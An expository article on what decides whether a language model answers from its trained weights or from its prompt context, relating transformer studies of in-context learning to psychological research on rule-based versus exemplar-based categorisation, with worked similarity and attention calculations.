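# What decides whether a language model's behaviour comes from its weights or from its context

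## Weights, context and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. It can draw an answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or from its context, the text it is currently processing. Usually the two agree or only one is relevant, but sometimes they conflict. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, to answer that a person called Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then wrote in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an imaginary city, and asked where she lives. The model still answered Kingston. It had also learned that Benjamin lives in Buenos Aires and Liz in London, but for them it gave the city in the prompt.

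The reason those cases came out differently matters for behaviour as well as for facts. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes standing instructions for it, which may call for a tone or judgement that training has discouraged. How much these instructions can change the model's behaviour depends on when context prevails over weights. This is easiest to study with facts and labels, because an experimenter can control exactly what the model has seen.

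### How a language model stores and reads information

A model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, the company's language model. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the weights, or parameters, and Gemini Nano 1 has 1.8 billion of them.

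Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The model reads a passage of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to more text. No step explicitly records facts, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes the facts a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

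Developers run this procedure first on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller, selected set (fine-tuning). In the notation of *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026), fine-tuning changes the pre-trained weights W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the change that minimises the total loss on the new examples. Fine-tuning on a set of eight questions, including the Kaitlyn question, raised the probability of "Kingston" from below one in a thousand to almost one. Larger-scale fine-tuning turns a pre-trained text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

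Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while its context changes from one conversation to the next. The context is the tokens that the model can look back on as it writes. The context window is the maximum number of these tokens, which Anthropic puts at up to a million for current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Besides the user's messages, the context includes text that software places before the first message, such as notes from earlier conversations and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that includes instructions from the company, developers and users. The model processes the whole context again on every turn, so the system prompt is as much a part of the input for the last reply as for the first.

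Most current language models are transformers, which use their context through attention. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, describe attention as working out, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one should influence the way the network represents the other. When a prompt mentions Kaitlyn's city and then asks about Kaitlyn, attention lets the second "Kaitlyn" draw on the first and on the words beside it. The network computes these influences anew for each text, using the same weights.

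### Two kinds of learning

In-weights learning stores information in a network's parameters during training, so the information is available whatever the current input contains. In-context learning uses information in the current input to change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. It can work from one or two examples, whereas in-weights learning is slow and needs many. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, call in-weights learning permanent and in-context learning ephemeral. Information a model takes from its context exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for the current input.

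*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats the two as channels through which the same data can reach a model. Call the data D (the sentence about Kaitlyn, say) and the query Q. In slightly simplified notation, the two predictions are:

- through the context: p(Q | Z; θ₀), where θ₀ stands for the original weights and Z for a temporary memory that the model computes from D;
- through fine-tuning: p(Q | ∅; θ_D), where θ_D stands for the weights after training on D and ∅ for an empty context.

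### Three probes

Measuring a network's accuracy on material like its training data, the usual test of what it has learned, does not show whether it relies on its weights or its context, because both often lead to the same answer. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, with a ninth character for the network to label. In many sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight. Each character also kept the same label throughout training. In these sequences, a network could therefore answer correctly either by copying the label from the context or by remembering it from training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues call a preference for either strategy a "bias", since neither is the correct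 one.

Models with similarly high training accuracy can differ greatly in how well they use context. Most of the small transformers that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained came close to 100% on training items. On a test they could solve only by using the context, some of these scored near 100% and others about 10%, which is chance with ten possible answers.

Researchers get around the problem with three kinds of test item, which they present after training and without feedback. A vocabulary exercise, adapted from an analogy by Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, shows how the items work. Suppose a learner has practised on lists of French words with English translations, and at the end of each list had to translate one of the French words from that list.

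| Item | What the learner sees | Answer from context | Answer from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training item | chien: dog; chat: cat; oiseau: bird; chat: ? | cat | cat |
| Novel item | hund: dog; katze: cat; vogel: bird; katze: ? | cat | none |
| Known item, absent from the context | hund: dog; pferd: horse; vogel: bird; chat: ? | none | cat |
| Conflict test | hund: dog; chat: kitty; vogel: bird; chat: ? | kitty | cat |

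Testing a model on items it never saw in training can show whether it is using its context. A learner with no German can translate "katze" only by finding it earlier in the list and copying what followed. A commercial language model has read a lot of German and may already know the word, which is a reason to use invented words or arbitrary labels instead. Chan, Santoro and colleagues kept some characters out of training. In each test sequence they showed two of these characters, four times each, and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1. They compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so a network that repeated either label without matching it to a character would do no better than chance, which was one half. When they ran the same test on familiar characters with the new labels, accuracy was only slightly higher.

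One test for knowledge stored in the weights uses a query item from training, with the label it had there, and a context that contains no match for it. With 1,600 possible labels, chance is 1 in 1,600, so even a modest score is evidence that the network remembers the label. A low score is harder to interpret, because it may reflect an unfamiliar kind of sequence as well as a gap in memory. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that if every training sequence contained a match for the query, a sequence without one is unlike anything the network has seen. Networks did much better on this test when their training had included some sequences without a match.

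**Conflict tests.** A conflict test sets the context against the weights, so the answer shows which one the learner follows. The first two probes measure what a learner can do when only one source is useful. Singh, Chan and colleagues swapped two labels in the context, so that a character labelled 23 throughout training was now labelled 24, and the character labelled 24 was now labelled 23. For the first character, an answer of 24 comes from the context and an answer of 23 from the weights. The Kaitlyn question has the same structure. A learner may also give a third answer, so Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, who call these "arbitrage" trials, score agreement with the context and agreement with memory separately.

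*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a paper on deployed language models, distinguishes context-memory conflict, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, from intra-memory conflict, where the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. Facts that change over time or that people dispute are prone to intra-memory conflict. A model that follows the prompt on such a fact may have had no settled memory to override, in which case the result is weak evidence about the strength of the context. Experiments with fixed, artificial labels avoid this problem.

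### Where the distinction blurs

Learning through the context depends on the original weights θ₀, which appear in its formula, because they store the skill that the network applies to new material. The network has to learn by gradient descent how to look back and copy. One circuit with this ability is the induction head, which uses attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. Training does not always produce such an ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues never obtained in-context learning from recurrent networks, an older design without attention, and transformers also failed to develop it when trained on unsuitable data.

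The context may also only activate knowledge a model already has. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training, and some evidence fits that description. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that examples in a prompt bring memorised training data to the surface, and that where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated closely with memorisation. A better score with examples is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from them. But activating existing knowledge cannot explain every case, because the networks of Chan, Santoro and colleagues labelled characters that had never occurred in training, with labels drawn at random for that one sequence.

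Apparent recall can depend on the context in turn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 classes of character. When neither the character nor its label appeared in the context, the network barely beat chance. They then put the correct label into the context but attached it to the wrong character. In the vocabulary exercise that would be "hund: cat; vogel: bird; chat: ?". On this test, the network's accuracy at the end of training was 98.7%, against a chance level of 50%. The network had stored the link between character and label, but could use it only to choose among labels in the context. This hybrid is called context-constrained in-weights learning.

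A conflict test with swapped labels cannot distinguish this hybrid from plain recall, because both labels are in the context and the network can pick the old one. Kaitlyn's case is different because the word "Kingston" was not in the prompt. The wording of the prompt still mattered, though. The memorised cities became much less probable when Chan, Chen and colleagues added a remark about the weather.

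### Where information comes from and how it generalises

Knowing whether an answer came from the weights or the context doesn't tell us how the model generalised from examples to a new case. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) treat these as separate questions in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Rule-based generalisation classifies a new item by the fewest features that account for the examples, while exemplar-based generalisation classifies it by its overall similarity to particular examples, whether remembered from training or present in the context.

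Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "blick", a blue square is called "dax", and a learner must name a blue circle. Colour alone accounts for the three known names, so a learner that follows a rule answers "dax". A learner that compares examples is equally likely to give either name, because the blue circle is as similar to the red circle (same shape) as to the blue square (same colour). An experimenter can supply the three known cases through training or in the prompt. A learner can use either method with either source, and its answers for the blue circle show which method it uses with each.

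Whether a model draws on its weights or its context is a separate question from whether it generalises by rule or by example. An induction head that copies the label of a matching item generalises by example from the context, and a network can equally well hold a rule in its weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues found this pairing in small transformers trained from scratch, which generalised by rule from the weights and by example from the context. Some experiments use the opposite pairing, which makes it easy to think of weights as a store of past examples and context as material for reasoning. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's task, using the context means applying a rule about position (the correct label lies three steps clockwise from the matching image), while the weights hold associations between single images and labels.

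Whether to train information into a model or put it in the prompt depends partly on how the model should generalise from it. A developer who writes three sample refusals into a system prompt needs to know whether the model will refuse only requests that resemble those three or will apply the principle behind them.

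## People who are given a rule but remember examples

The contrast between rules and examples comes from psychological research on how people sort things into categories. A rule and a remembered example usually lead to the same answer, so Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested cases where they lead to different ones in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991). They told people a rule that was always correct, had them practise on examples that obeyed it, and then showed them new items that belonged to one category under the rule but resembled a practised example from the other. Almost half the time, people chose the category of the similar example, and when they did follow the rule, they were slower.

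### Builders and diggers

*On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* (Noelle, 2001) describes the main experiment. The items were cartoon animals that either built or dug their homes. Each animal had five features with two possible values, such as a round or an angular body. Participants learned at the start that a builder has at least two of three features (for example, an angular body, spots and long legs) and that every other animal is a digger. The other two features were irrelevant.

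Allen and Brooks used sixteen animals, in eight pairs. Partners differed only in whether they had spots, while any other two animals differed in at least two features. In practice, participants classified one animal from each pair five times, and after every answer they saw two slides of the animal building or digging. They then classified these eight animals and their eight new partners without feedback. For half of the new animals, the change in spots also changed the category, so the familiar partner was misleading. The other new animals were in the same category as their partners, which made those partners helpful.

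Participants correctly classified about 80% of the new animals with a helpful partner, but only about 55% of those with a misleading partner. Correct answers also took much longer when the partner was misleading. Allen and Brooks concluded that a new animal reminded people of its partner, and that people often gave the partner's category instead of applying the rule. If people had gone by the partner alone, they would have misclassified every animal with a misleading partner, so the rule evidently still had some influence. The partner's effect almost vanished when the animals appeared as lists of words instead of pictures.

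### Better controls

The animals with misleading partners may have been harder to classify. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, identified two flaws in the design that would affect even a person who remembered no examples. An animal with all or none of the builder's three features is easy because any two features are enough to classify it. Adding or removing spots never changes its category, so all the easy animals had helpful partners. The order of the features in the rule also mattered. Changing the spots changes the category only when the other two features point to different categories. If the rule listed spots last, a person checking the features in order could stop after two when the partner was helpful, but always needed the third when it was misleading.

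Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students, using a later set of drawings from Brooks's group in which the number of legs counted rather than their length. They moved spots to the middle of the rule and compared only animals that required all three checks. Neither errors nor response times now differed significantly. Students misclassified 10% of the animals with a misleading partner and 6% of the others, with median response times of 1,576 and 1,519 milliseconds. A gap reappeared when the analysis included the easy animals, but response times had also differed during practice, before anyone had seen the look-alikes.

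Making the partners look more alike brought the effect back. In the next experiment, partners differed in body shape instead of spots, and separate raters judged these pairs to be more alike. The 20 students misclassified 45% of the animals with a misleading partner, against 3% of the others. Among the 14 students with enough correct answers to time, correct responses took 2,270 milliseconds with a misleading partner and 1,644 with a helpful one. The corresponding practice animals showed no such difference. The students had the rule in front of them on a sheet of paper throughout, so forgetting it cannot explain their errors.

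Hahn, Prat-Sala, Pothos and Brumby (2010) avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by varying only features that their rule did not mention. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes the experiments. Participants learned which three features an object must have to belong to a category, studied twelve examples and then judged 96 new objects. They made few errors, between 5% and 9% on average, but when an object fitted the rule, they accepted it 62 milliseconds faster if it resembled the examples. With feedback after every answer, participants made fewer errors, but the difference in speed grew to 114 milliseconds.

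### Similarity as arithmetic

In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published an influential mathematical model of exemplar-based generalisation, called the context model (the name is unrelated to a language model's context). It compares a new item with every stored example. For each comparison, it scores every feature 1 if the two items match and between 0 and 1 if they do not, then multiplies the scores to get the items' similarity. A single very close match can therefore count for more than several moderate ones.

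Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the 1980s to features that vary by degrees, such as size. His generalised context model has three steps. For a new item i and a stored example j, with xᵢₖ and xⱼₖ as their values on feature k:

- distance: d(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ·|xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|
- similarity: s(i, j) = exp(−c·d(i, j))
- probability of choosing category A: the summed similarity of i to the examples in A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored examples

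The weight wₖ is feature k's share of attention, and the weights add up to 1. The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. For features with two values, this version reduces to the context model, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

The blicks and daxes from the previous section provide a small example. A red circle and a red square are blicks, a blue square is a dax, and the new item is a blue circle. A mismatch on either feature counts as a difference of 1, and c is 4.

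| Attention to colour and shape | Similarity to red circle (blick) | Similarity to red square (blick) | Similarity to blue square (dax) | Probability of "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.670 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.96 |

With equal attention the choice is nearly even. It slightly favours "blick" because the red square, which shares nothing with the blue circle, still adds a little similarity. As attention moves to colour, the model's answers approach those of someone who follows the rule "blue things are daxes", although the model contains only three stored examples and two attention weights. Raising c to 10 in the last row brings the probability of "dax" above 0.999.

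The same formulas apply to the builders and diggers. With c at 8 and the sixteen animals that Thibaut and Gelaes list for their first experiment, they give these rates of correct answers:

| Attention | Misleading partner | Helpful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal across all five features | 34% | 76% |
| Twice as much for each feature in the rule | 52% | 81% |
| Only on the three features in the rule | 88% | 94% |
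| *People in Allen and Brooks's experiment* | *about 55%* | *about 80%* |

When attention is spread equally across the features, each mismatch cuts similarity to about a fifth. A misleading partner has one mismatch, so its similarity is about 0.2. Animals in the correct category have at least two, so their similarity is at most about 0.04. Doubling the attention to the rule's features brings the model's scores close to those of Allen and Brooks's participants, although the model was never given a rule. This is weak evidence that people work the same way, because c and the attention weights can be adjusted freely to match only two scores. When all the attention goes to the rule's features, the remaining six-point gap comes entirely from the easy animals, which is the first flaw that Thibaut and Gelaes found.

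Exemplar theory can also explain the slower responses. In a version that Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri published in 1997, stored examples race to be retrieved, and each retrieval moves a running count towards one category or the other. The person answers when the count reaches a threshold. Retrieving a misleading partner moves the count towards the wrong category, so a correct answer takes longer.

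None of this explains why people would attend to irrelevant features when they have a perfect rule. Noelle suggests that the habit is sensible in general, because teachers' rules are often approximate and things that look alike usually do belong together. He tested the idea with a model of memory that retrieves whatever is most likely to be useful, given how recently and often each memory has been used and how well it matches the present situation. The model stored the rule as one memory and each practised animal as another. At first it nearly always retrieved the rule, and it made errors on only 12% of animals with misleading partners, compared with 45% for people. Once Noelle let the model rehearse its latest memories, the figure rose to 42%. When he let the rule match the animals' features directly, as it does when both are words, the model followed the rule again, as people did. However,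 the results depended heavily on one setting for the strength of associations. A theory about recalling the rule also does not easily explain Thibaut and Gelaes's results, because their students could read the rule off a sheet of paper.

### Rules with exceptions, and two systems at once

In 1994, Nosofsky, Palmeri and Stephen McKinley developed a rule-based alternative, RULEX ("rule plus exception"). It describes learners who must work out a category for themselves. They first try rules that use one feature. If none is good enough, they try combinations of features, or keep an imperfect rule and memorise parts of the exceptions. Different people can settle on different rules, which allowed RULEX to fit group results that psychologists had treated as signs of exemplar memory. But a perfect rule has no exceptions to memorise, so RULEX alone doesn't explain Allen and Brooks's effect.

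Other theories combine two processes. Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed one such theory, COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), in 1998. In COVIS, a verbal system tests rules that a person could put into words, while an implicit system gradually learns through reward which response goes with each region of the space of possible items. The verbal system dominates at first, and the implicit system takes over only if it proves more successful over many trials. Elliott Waldron and Ashby (2001) supported this division by giving people a second task while they learned. The second task disrupted learning a one-feature rule more than learning a category that required several features together, as expected if it occupied the verbal system.

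Nosofsky and John Kruschke (2002) replied that a single exemplar system could produce the same result. They used ALCOVE, a network version of the generalised context model that learns its attention weights from feedback. Learning a category that depends on one feature benefits most from focused attention, so it is disrupted most if the second task stops people from learning where to attend. However, ALCOVE predicts too little disruption unless the second task stops attention learning completely.

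ATRIUM ("attention to rules and instances in a unified model"), by Michael Erickson and Kruschke (1998), combines a rule module with an exemplar module based on ALCOVE. A gate learns how much weight to give each module for each item. Erickson and Kruschke taught people categories that followed a rule with a few exceptions, then tested them on items beyond the range they had practised. People extended the rule to these items even when the nearest practised example was an exception, which is hard to explain by similarity alone.

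Brumby and Hahn argue that such mixed models fail on a perfect rule. They simulated one that John Anderson and Jonathan Betz built in 2001 by combining RULEX with Nosofsky and Palmeri's exemplar race. For each decision, the model uses the route with the better expected trade-off between accuracy and time. When it took the exemplar route on 10% of trials, it roughly matched people who received no feedback: it was 46 milliseconds faster on similar items, and people were 62 milliseconds faster. With feedback, the model used the exemplar route less because that route led to mistakes. Its advantage on similar items therefore shrank to 34 milliseconds, while the human advantage was 114.

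COVIS and ATRIUM have the same problem. In COVIS, the implicit system should never take over from a rule that is always right. In ATRIUM, the gate learns from errors, so it should shift away from the examples. Brumby and Hahn propose instead that remembered examples help people find the relevant features in a picture before they decide on a category. If so, a person can apply the rule faithfully and still be faster with a familiar-looking object. The proposal fits the small differences in speed that Hahn and colleagues measured, but it does not readily explain why Thibaut and Gelaes's students gave the wrong answer 45% of the time.

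### Telling the models apart

The attention weights create a wider problem because, as Brumby and Hahn point out, an exemplar model with ideal weights classifies exactly as the rule does. Rule models can also produce the same results as exemplar models, particularly in group averages. Suppose people know only that a red circle is a blick and a blue square is a dax, and must name a red square. Half go by colour and say "blick", and half go by shape and say "dax". Across the group, 50% of answers are "blick", which is also the probability the generalised context model gives for each person if attention is split equally between colour and shape. Critics therefore object that a good fit may be better evidence of a model's flexibility than of what people store.

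In *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), Rouder and Ratcliff accept that the two theories often make the same predictions, but argue that suitable experiments can separate them. In the evidence they review, people used rules when the items were easy to confuse and examples when the items were distinct, so neither theory is supported alone. This fits Allen and Brooks's result, since their drawings were individually recognisable.

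Researchers can also choose test items on which the theories disagree, such as the blue circle. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) calls this arrangement "partial exposure" and reports that people typically follow the rule and call the circle a dax. Testing individuals avoids the problem with averages. In an experiment from *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, participants learned which foods caused an allergic reaction, under a rule that two foods together have the opposite effect to each food alone. If banana and avocado each cause a reaction, someone who has learned the rule expects none from the pair, while someone who goes by the ingredients expects one. Each participant's answers about such pairs showed which kind of learner they were.

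Eye movements provide evidence that does not depend on people's answers. People who recall something they saw on a screen tend to look at the now empty place where it appeared. *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* compared how often 48 participants did this with a model's estimate of how far each relied on similarity instead of a rule. Participants with higher estimates looked at the empty places more (a rank correlation of 0.25). The correlation is modest, but there would be no reason to expect it if the model only matched people's answers without capturing how they reached them.

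A simpler argument against a pure exemplar account of Allen and Brooks's experiment is that people can apply a rule before they have seen any examples. Noelle and Cottrell (2000), in *Individual Differences in Exemplar-Based Interference During Instructed Category Learning*, had students practise classifying circles of various sizes, each with a line at one of four angles. Later they gave the students a new rule for the same circles and no feedback. Most answers followed the new rule, although the only labelled examples the students remembered came from the old one. The generalised context model could produce these answers only if something outside it turned the instruction into new examples or labels.

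Noelle and Cottrell found that practice reliably interfered with a rule when the rule included an exception, but not when the rule was simple. They had expected this difference because of a network they described in *Modeling Interference Effects In Instructed Category Learning* (1996). In that network, an instruction is a pattern of activity that steers the response, while practice on examples changes the connection weights in proportion to the remaining error. A rule that is hard to apply leaves more error, so practice changes the weights more and disturbs the response to new items. The instruction competes with stored examples much as a prompt can compete with a language model's training.

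## Do transformers generalise by rule or by example?

The blue circle that might be a blick or a dax comes from a test that works on both people and machines. Ishita Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Thomas Griffiths devised it for *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, and Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues then gave it to transformers. They found that the transformers generalised by rule from information in their weights and by example from information in their context. This is the opposite of what many people expect, and it does not hold for every network or kind of training.

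### The partial exposure test

Each item has two features. Call the possible values of the first A and B, and those of the second X and W. Only the first feature determines the label. The learner sees three of the four combinations and has to label the fourth:

- AX (red circle): blick
- AW (red square): blick
- BW (blue square): dax
- BX (blue circle): ?

A rule learner classifies by colour and answers "dax". An exemplar learner is equally likely to give either name, because the red circle and the blue square match the blue circle equally well.

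The red square is what separates the two learners. Without it, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, and neither learner has grounds to choose. Adding it shows the rule learner that squares can have either name, so shape cannot be the rule. It barely affects the exemplar learner, because it has nothing in common with the blue circle. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths compare three versions of the test:

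| Condition | Items seen | Rule learner on BX | Exemplar learner on BX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | AX, BW | undecided | undecided |
| Zero shot | AW, BW | B's label | B's label |
| Partial exposure | AX, AW, BW | B's label | undecided |

The cue-conflict condition shows whether a learner picks up one feature more easily than the other. The zero-shot condition tests whether it can learn the useful feature at all. A learner's exemplar score is its accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus its accuracy under partial exposure. A perfect rule learner scores 0, and an exemplar learner with no bias towards either feature scores 0.5. A learner can score in between if it gives the irrelevant feature some weight, but less than the useful one.

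### Small transformers trained from scratch

Chan and colleagues replaced the coloured shapes with lists of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature. Each feature had ten possible values, and each value had its own typical pattern of numbers, with small random variations. The two halves had the same form, so the input format didn't favour either feature. The twelve-layer transformers read twelve labelled items and then had to label one more, the query.

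To test generalisation from the weights, the experimenters trained networks on AX, AW and BW with permanent labels. The context held randomly chosen items that didn't help with the query. When BX then appeared as the query, the networks gave it B's label every time, in all ten training runs.

Testing how networks generalise from context took two stages, because a network first has to learn to use its context. In the first stage, each sequence contained three kinds of item, four times each, and the query was one of these kinds. The items and labels changed with each sequence, so the network could not rely on memory. It could solve the task by rule or by comparison, so this training favoured neither. In the second stage, the context contained AX, AW and BW, and the query was BX. The networks now gave A's label and B's label equally often, as an exemplar learner would. Random guessing could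 also produce an even split, so the context included a third label with its own examples, which a guessing network would have chosen as often as the other two.

Chan and colleagues removed the exemplar bias by training another network on sequences in which the context showed AX, AW and BW, the query was BX, and the correct answer was always B's label. On new sequences of this kind, the network followed the rule without exception. A transformer can therefore learn to extract a rule from its context, although this one was trained on exactly the pattern that the test required.

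The result for the weights has limits too. The networks that Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths tested also learned their examples in training, yet they relied heavily on resemblance to those examples. One was a recurrent network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the word "film" never appeared in training, the network correctly classified 84% of reviews that contained it. When the word appeared in training only in reviews of one kind, accuracy on reviews of the other kind that contained it fell to 30%. This was a hard case, because "film" was easier to learn than the tone of a review. But image classifiers showed the same tendency, even after the analysis adjusted for how easy the features were to learn. One classifier correctly identified the sex of blond men 75% of the time when its training set left out blond women, but only 60% of the time when blond women were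 included. These networks were not transformers, but they show that storing examples in weights does not guarantee that a network will generalise by rule.

### Language models in 2022

Chan and colleagues also tested pre-trained language models, using words for the colours and shapes. In one prompt, they stated that a red triangle is hib, a blue square is fep and a red square is hib, repeating each statement six times in random order. They then asked what a blue triangle is. Under the rule that colour determines the label, the answer is "fep".

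A language model may be biased towards one feature before it sees any examples, so an answer of "fep" could simply reflect a bias towards colour. To measure this bias, the control condition left out the red square, as in cue conflict. No rule then favoured either feature, so the answers showed the model's existing bias, which was towards colour. Chan and colleagues then measured how much more often the model gave the answer predicted by colour when the red square was present. They did the same for shape, using a prompt in which the red square was labelled "fep", so that only shape predicted the label and the rule's answer was "hib".

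A model with 70 billion parameters moved towards the predictive feature in both cases, so its use of the context was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model moved less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly moved at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that language is full of patterns that depend on a few features, and that only large models learn to look for them. Their small transformers fit this explanation in one respect, since adding layers or attention heads without changing the training data did not make them more rule-based. However, nobody varied the language models' training text, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The models also date from 2022 and lacked the kind of later training that current assistants receive, so the trend with size is better evidence that the balance between rules and examples can shift than of where it lies today.

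### Why attention favours comparison

In transformers, resemblance to examples in the context is a natural basis for an answer because of how attention works. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe it as a memory with separate parts for finding an item and for using it. Each earlier item j has a key kⱼ, which determines how well it matches, and a value vⱼ, which is the information it contributes. The current item has a query vector q. Attention then computes:

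- the weight on item j: aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√D) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√D)
- the output: Σⱼ aⱼ·vⱼ

The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the lists are alike. D is the length of the lists. The first formula, called a softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If the values carry labels, the output is a vote among the examples in the context, with similar examples counting for more.

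The generalised context model of human categorisation has the same form as attention, but it takes the exponential of a negative distance instead of a dot product. Ralston and Sloutsky, in *Retrieval of Hierarchically-Organized Concepts in a Recurrent Memory System*, show that dividing each exponential similarity by the total similarity gives a softmax over stored examples. Statisticians call averaging with weights like these kernel regression, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes attention's exponential as one of many possible measures of similarity.

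The blue circle shows how close the match can be. Write red and circle as +1, and blue and square as −1, so that the blue circle is (−1, +1). Use these pairs directly as queries and keys, and leave out the division by √D:

| Example in the context | Label | Dot product with the blue circle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (+1, +1) | blick | 0 | 0.47 |
| Red square (+1, −1) | blick | −2 | 0.06 |
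| Blue square (−1, −1) | dax | 0 | 0.47 |

The vote for "dax" is 0.47, the same value the generalised context model gave earlier with equal attention to colour and shape.

Some evidence from a working language model supports the comparison. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, labelled film reviews followed by a new one to classify. For each of its attention heads, the units that carry out the formulas above, they averaged the example labels using that head's attention weights. These averages matched up to 89.2% of the model's answers. Some of that agreement is expected, because there were only two labels and both the model and the best heads were usually right. A head's average was correct up to 86.4% of the time, and the model 89.6%, so they would agree on about 79% of reviews even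 if their errors were unrelated. The heads therefore do carry information about the model's particular choices, but less than a reader might infer from the 89.2% alone.

The likeness is limited, since a weighted average ignores the order of the examples, whereas Han and colleagues point out that reordering them can change a language model's answers. Han and colleagues also cannot explain why models often do well when the example labels are random. Even the small transformers did not match the generalised context model exactly. Chan and colleagues showed them BW twice as often as AX or AW, so that the two labels had equal numbers of examples. With the settings used above, a generalised context model that counts every copy would then favour B's label by nearly two to one, but the transformers split evenly between the two labels.

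A more important difference is that a transformer learns how to turn items into queries, keys and values. Gershman and colleagues contrast this with classical models of memory, which compare items in the form in which they are stored. If training produced queries and keys that carried only colour, the head in the example would follow the colour rule. But a rule in a prompt may hold only for that prompt, so the network has to work out from the examples which feature matters before it compares anything. The first stage of Chan and colleagues' training never required this.

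### How weights made of examples can follow a rule

Attention's resemblance to exemplar memory does not make it the opposite of the weights, because they can also be written as a memory of examples. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof by Irie and others for a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. After gradient descent, its output is:

xW₀ + Σₙ (x·xₙ)·eₙ

Here W₀ is the starting table, xₙ is the input at training step n, and eₙ is the correction made at that step, which depends on the error. As in attention, the layer compares the new input with earlier ones and adds up their contributions. But it stores corrections instead of labels, and its similarities can be negative.

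Those two differences are enough to produce a rule. Take a layer with one weight for colour and one for shape, both starting at zero, and train it to output −1 for blicks and +1 for daxes. It fits the three known items exactly with a weight of −1 on colour and 0 on shape, so it outputs +1 for the blue circle, a clear "dax". In the formula, this output comes entirely from the red square, because the red circle and the blue square each have a dot product of 0 with the blue circle. The blue circle is the exact opposite of the red square, so the corrections that push the red square towards "blick" during training also push the blue circle towards "dax". In the attention example, the red square could only add to the vote for "blick", because softmax weights are always positive.

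This shows why a set of weights can be described as both a "memory of examples" and a "rule", because the first term concerns what the weights are made from and the second concerns how the network treats a new item. It does not explain Chan and colleagues' result, since a transformer has many layers and is not linear.

### Two meanings of "rule"

Researchers still pair weights with examples and context with rules partly because they use "rule" in two ways, to mean either a procedure for reading the context or a way of comparing items that ignores all but a few features. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield use the first meaning when they define in-context learning as applying a rule to new queries, and in-weights learning as recalling past experience. Their rule about position doesn't specify which features of an image matter, because the query has an exact match in the context. The same network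 could follow this procedure perfectly and still go by overall resemblance when shown a blue circle.

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that rule-like training produces rule-like use of the context, although it seems to contradict them. Russin and colleagues deliberately trained a network on many tasks in which one feature was enough to determine an item's category, so that it would acquire a preference for rules in the second meaning. They then tested it on new categories, with 32 labelled items in the context that varied on two features. The network learned the categories well when a single feature determined them, but struggled when the category boundary ran diagonally, so that both features mattered.

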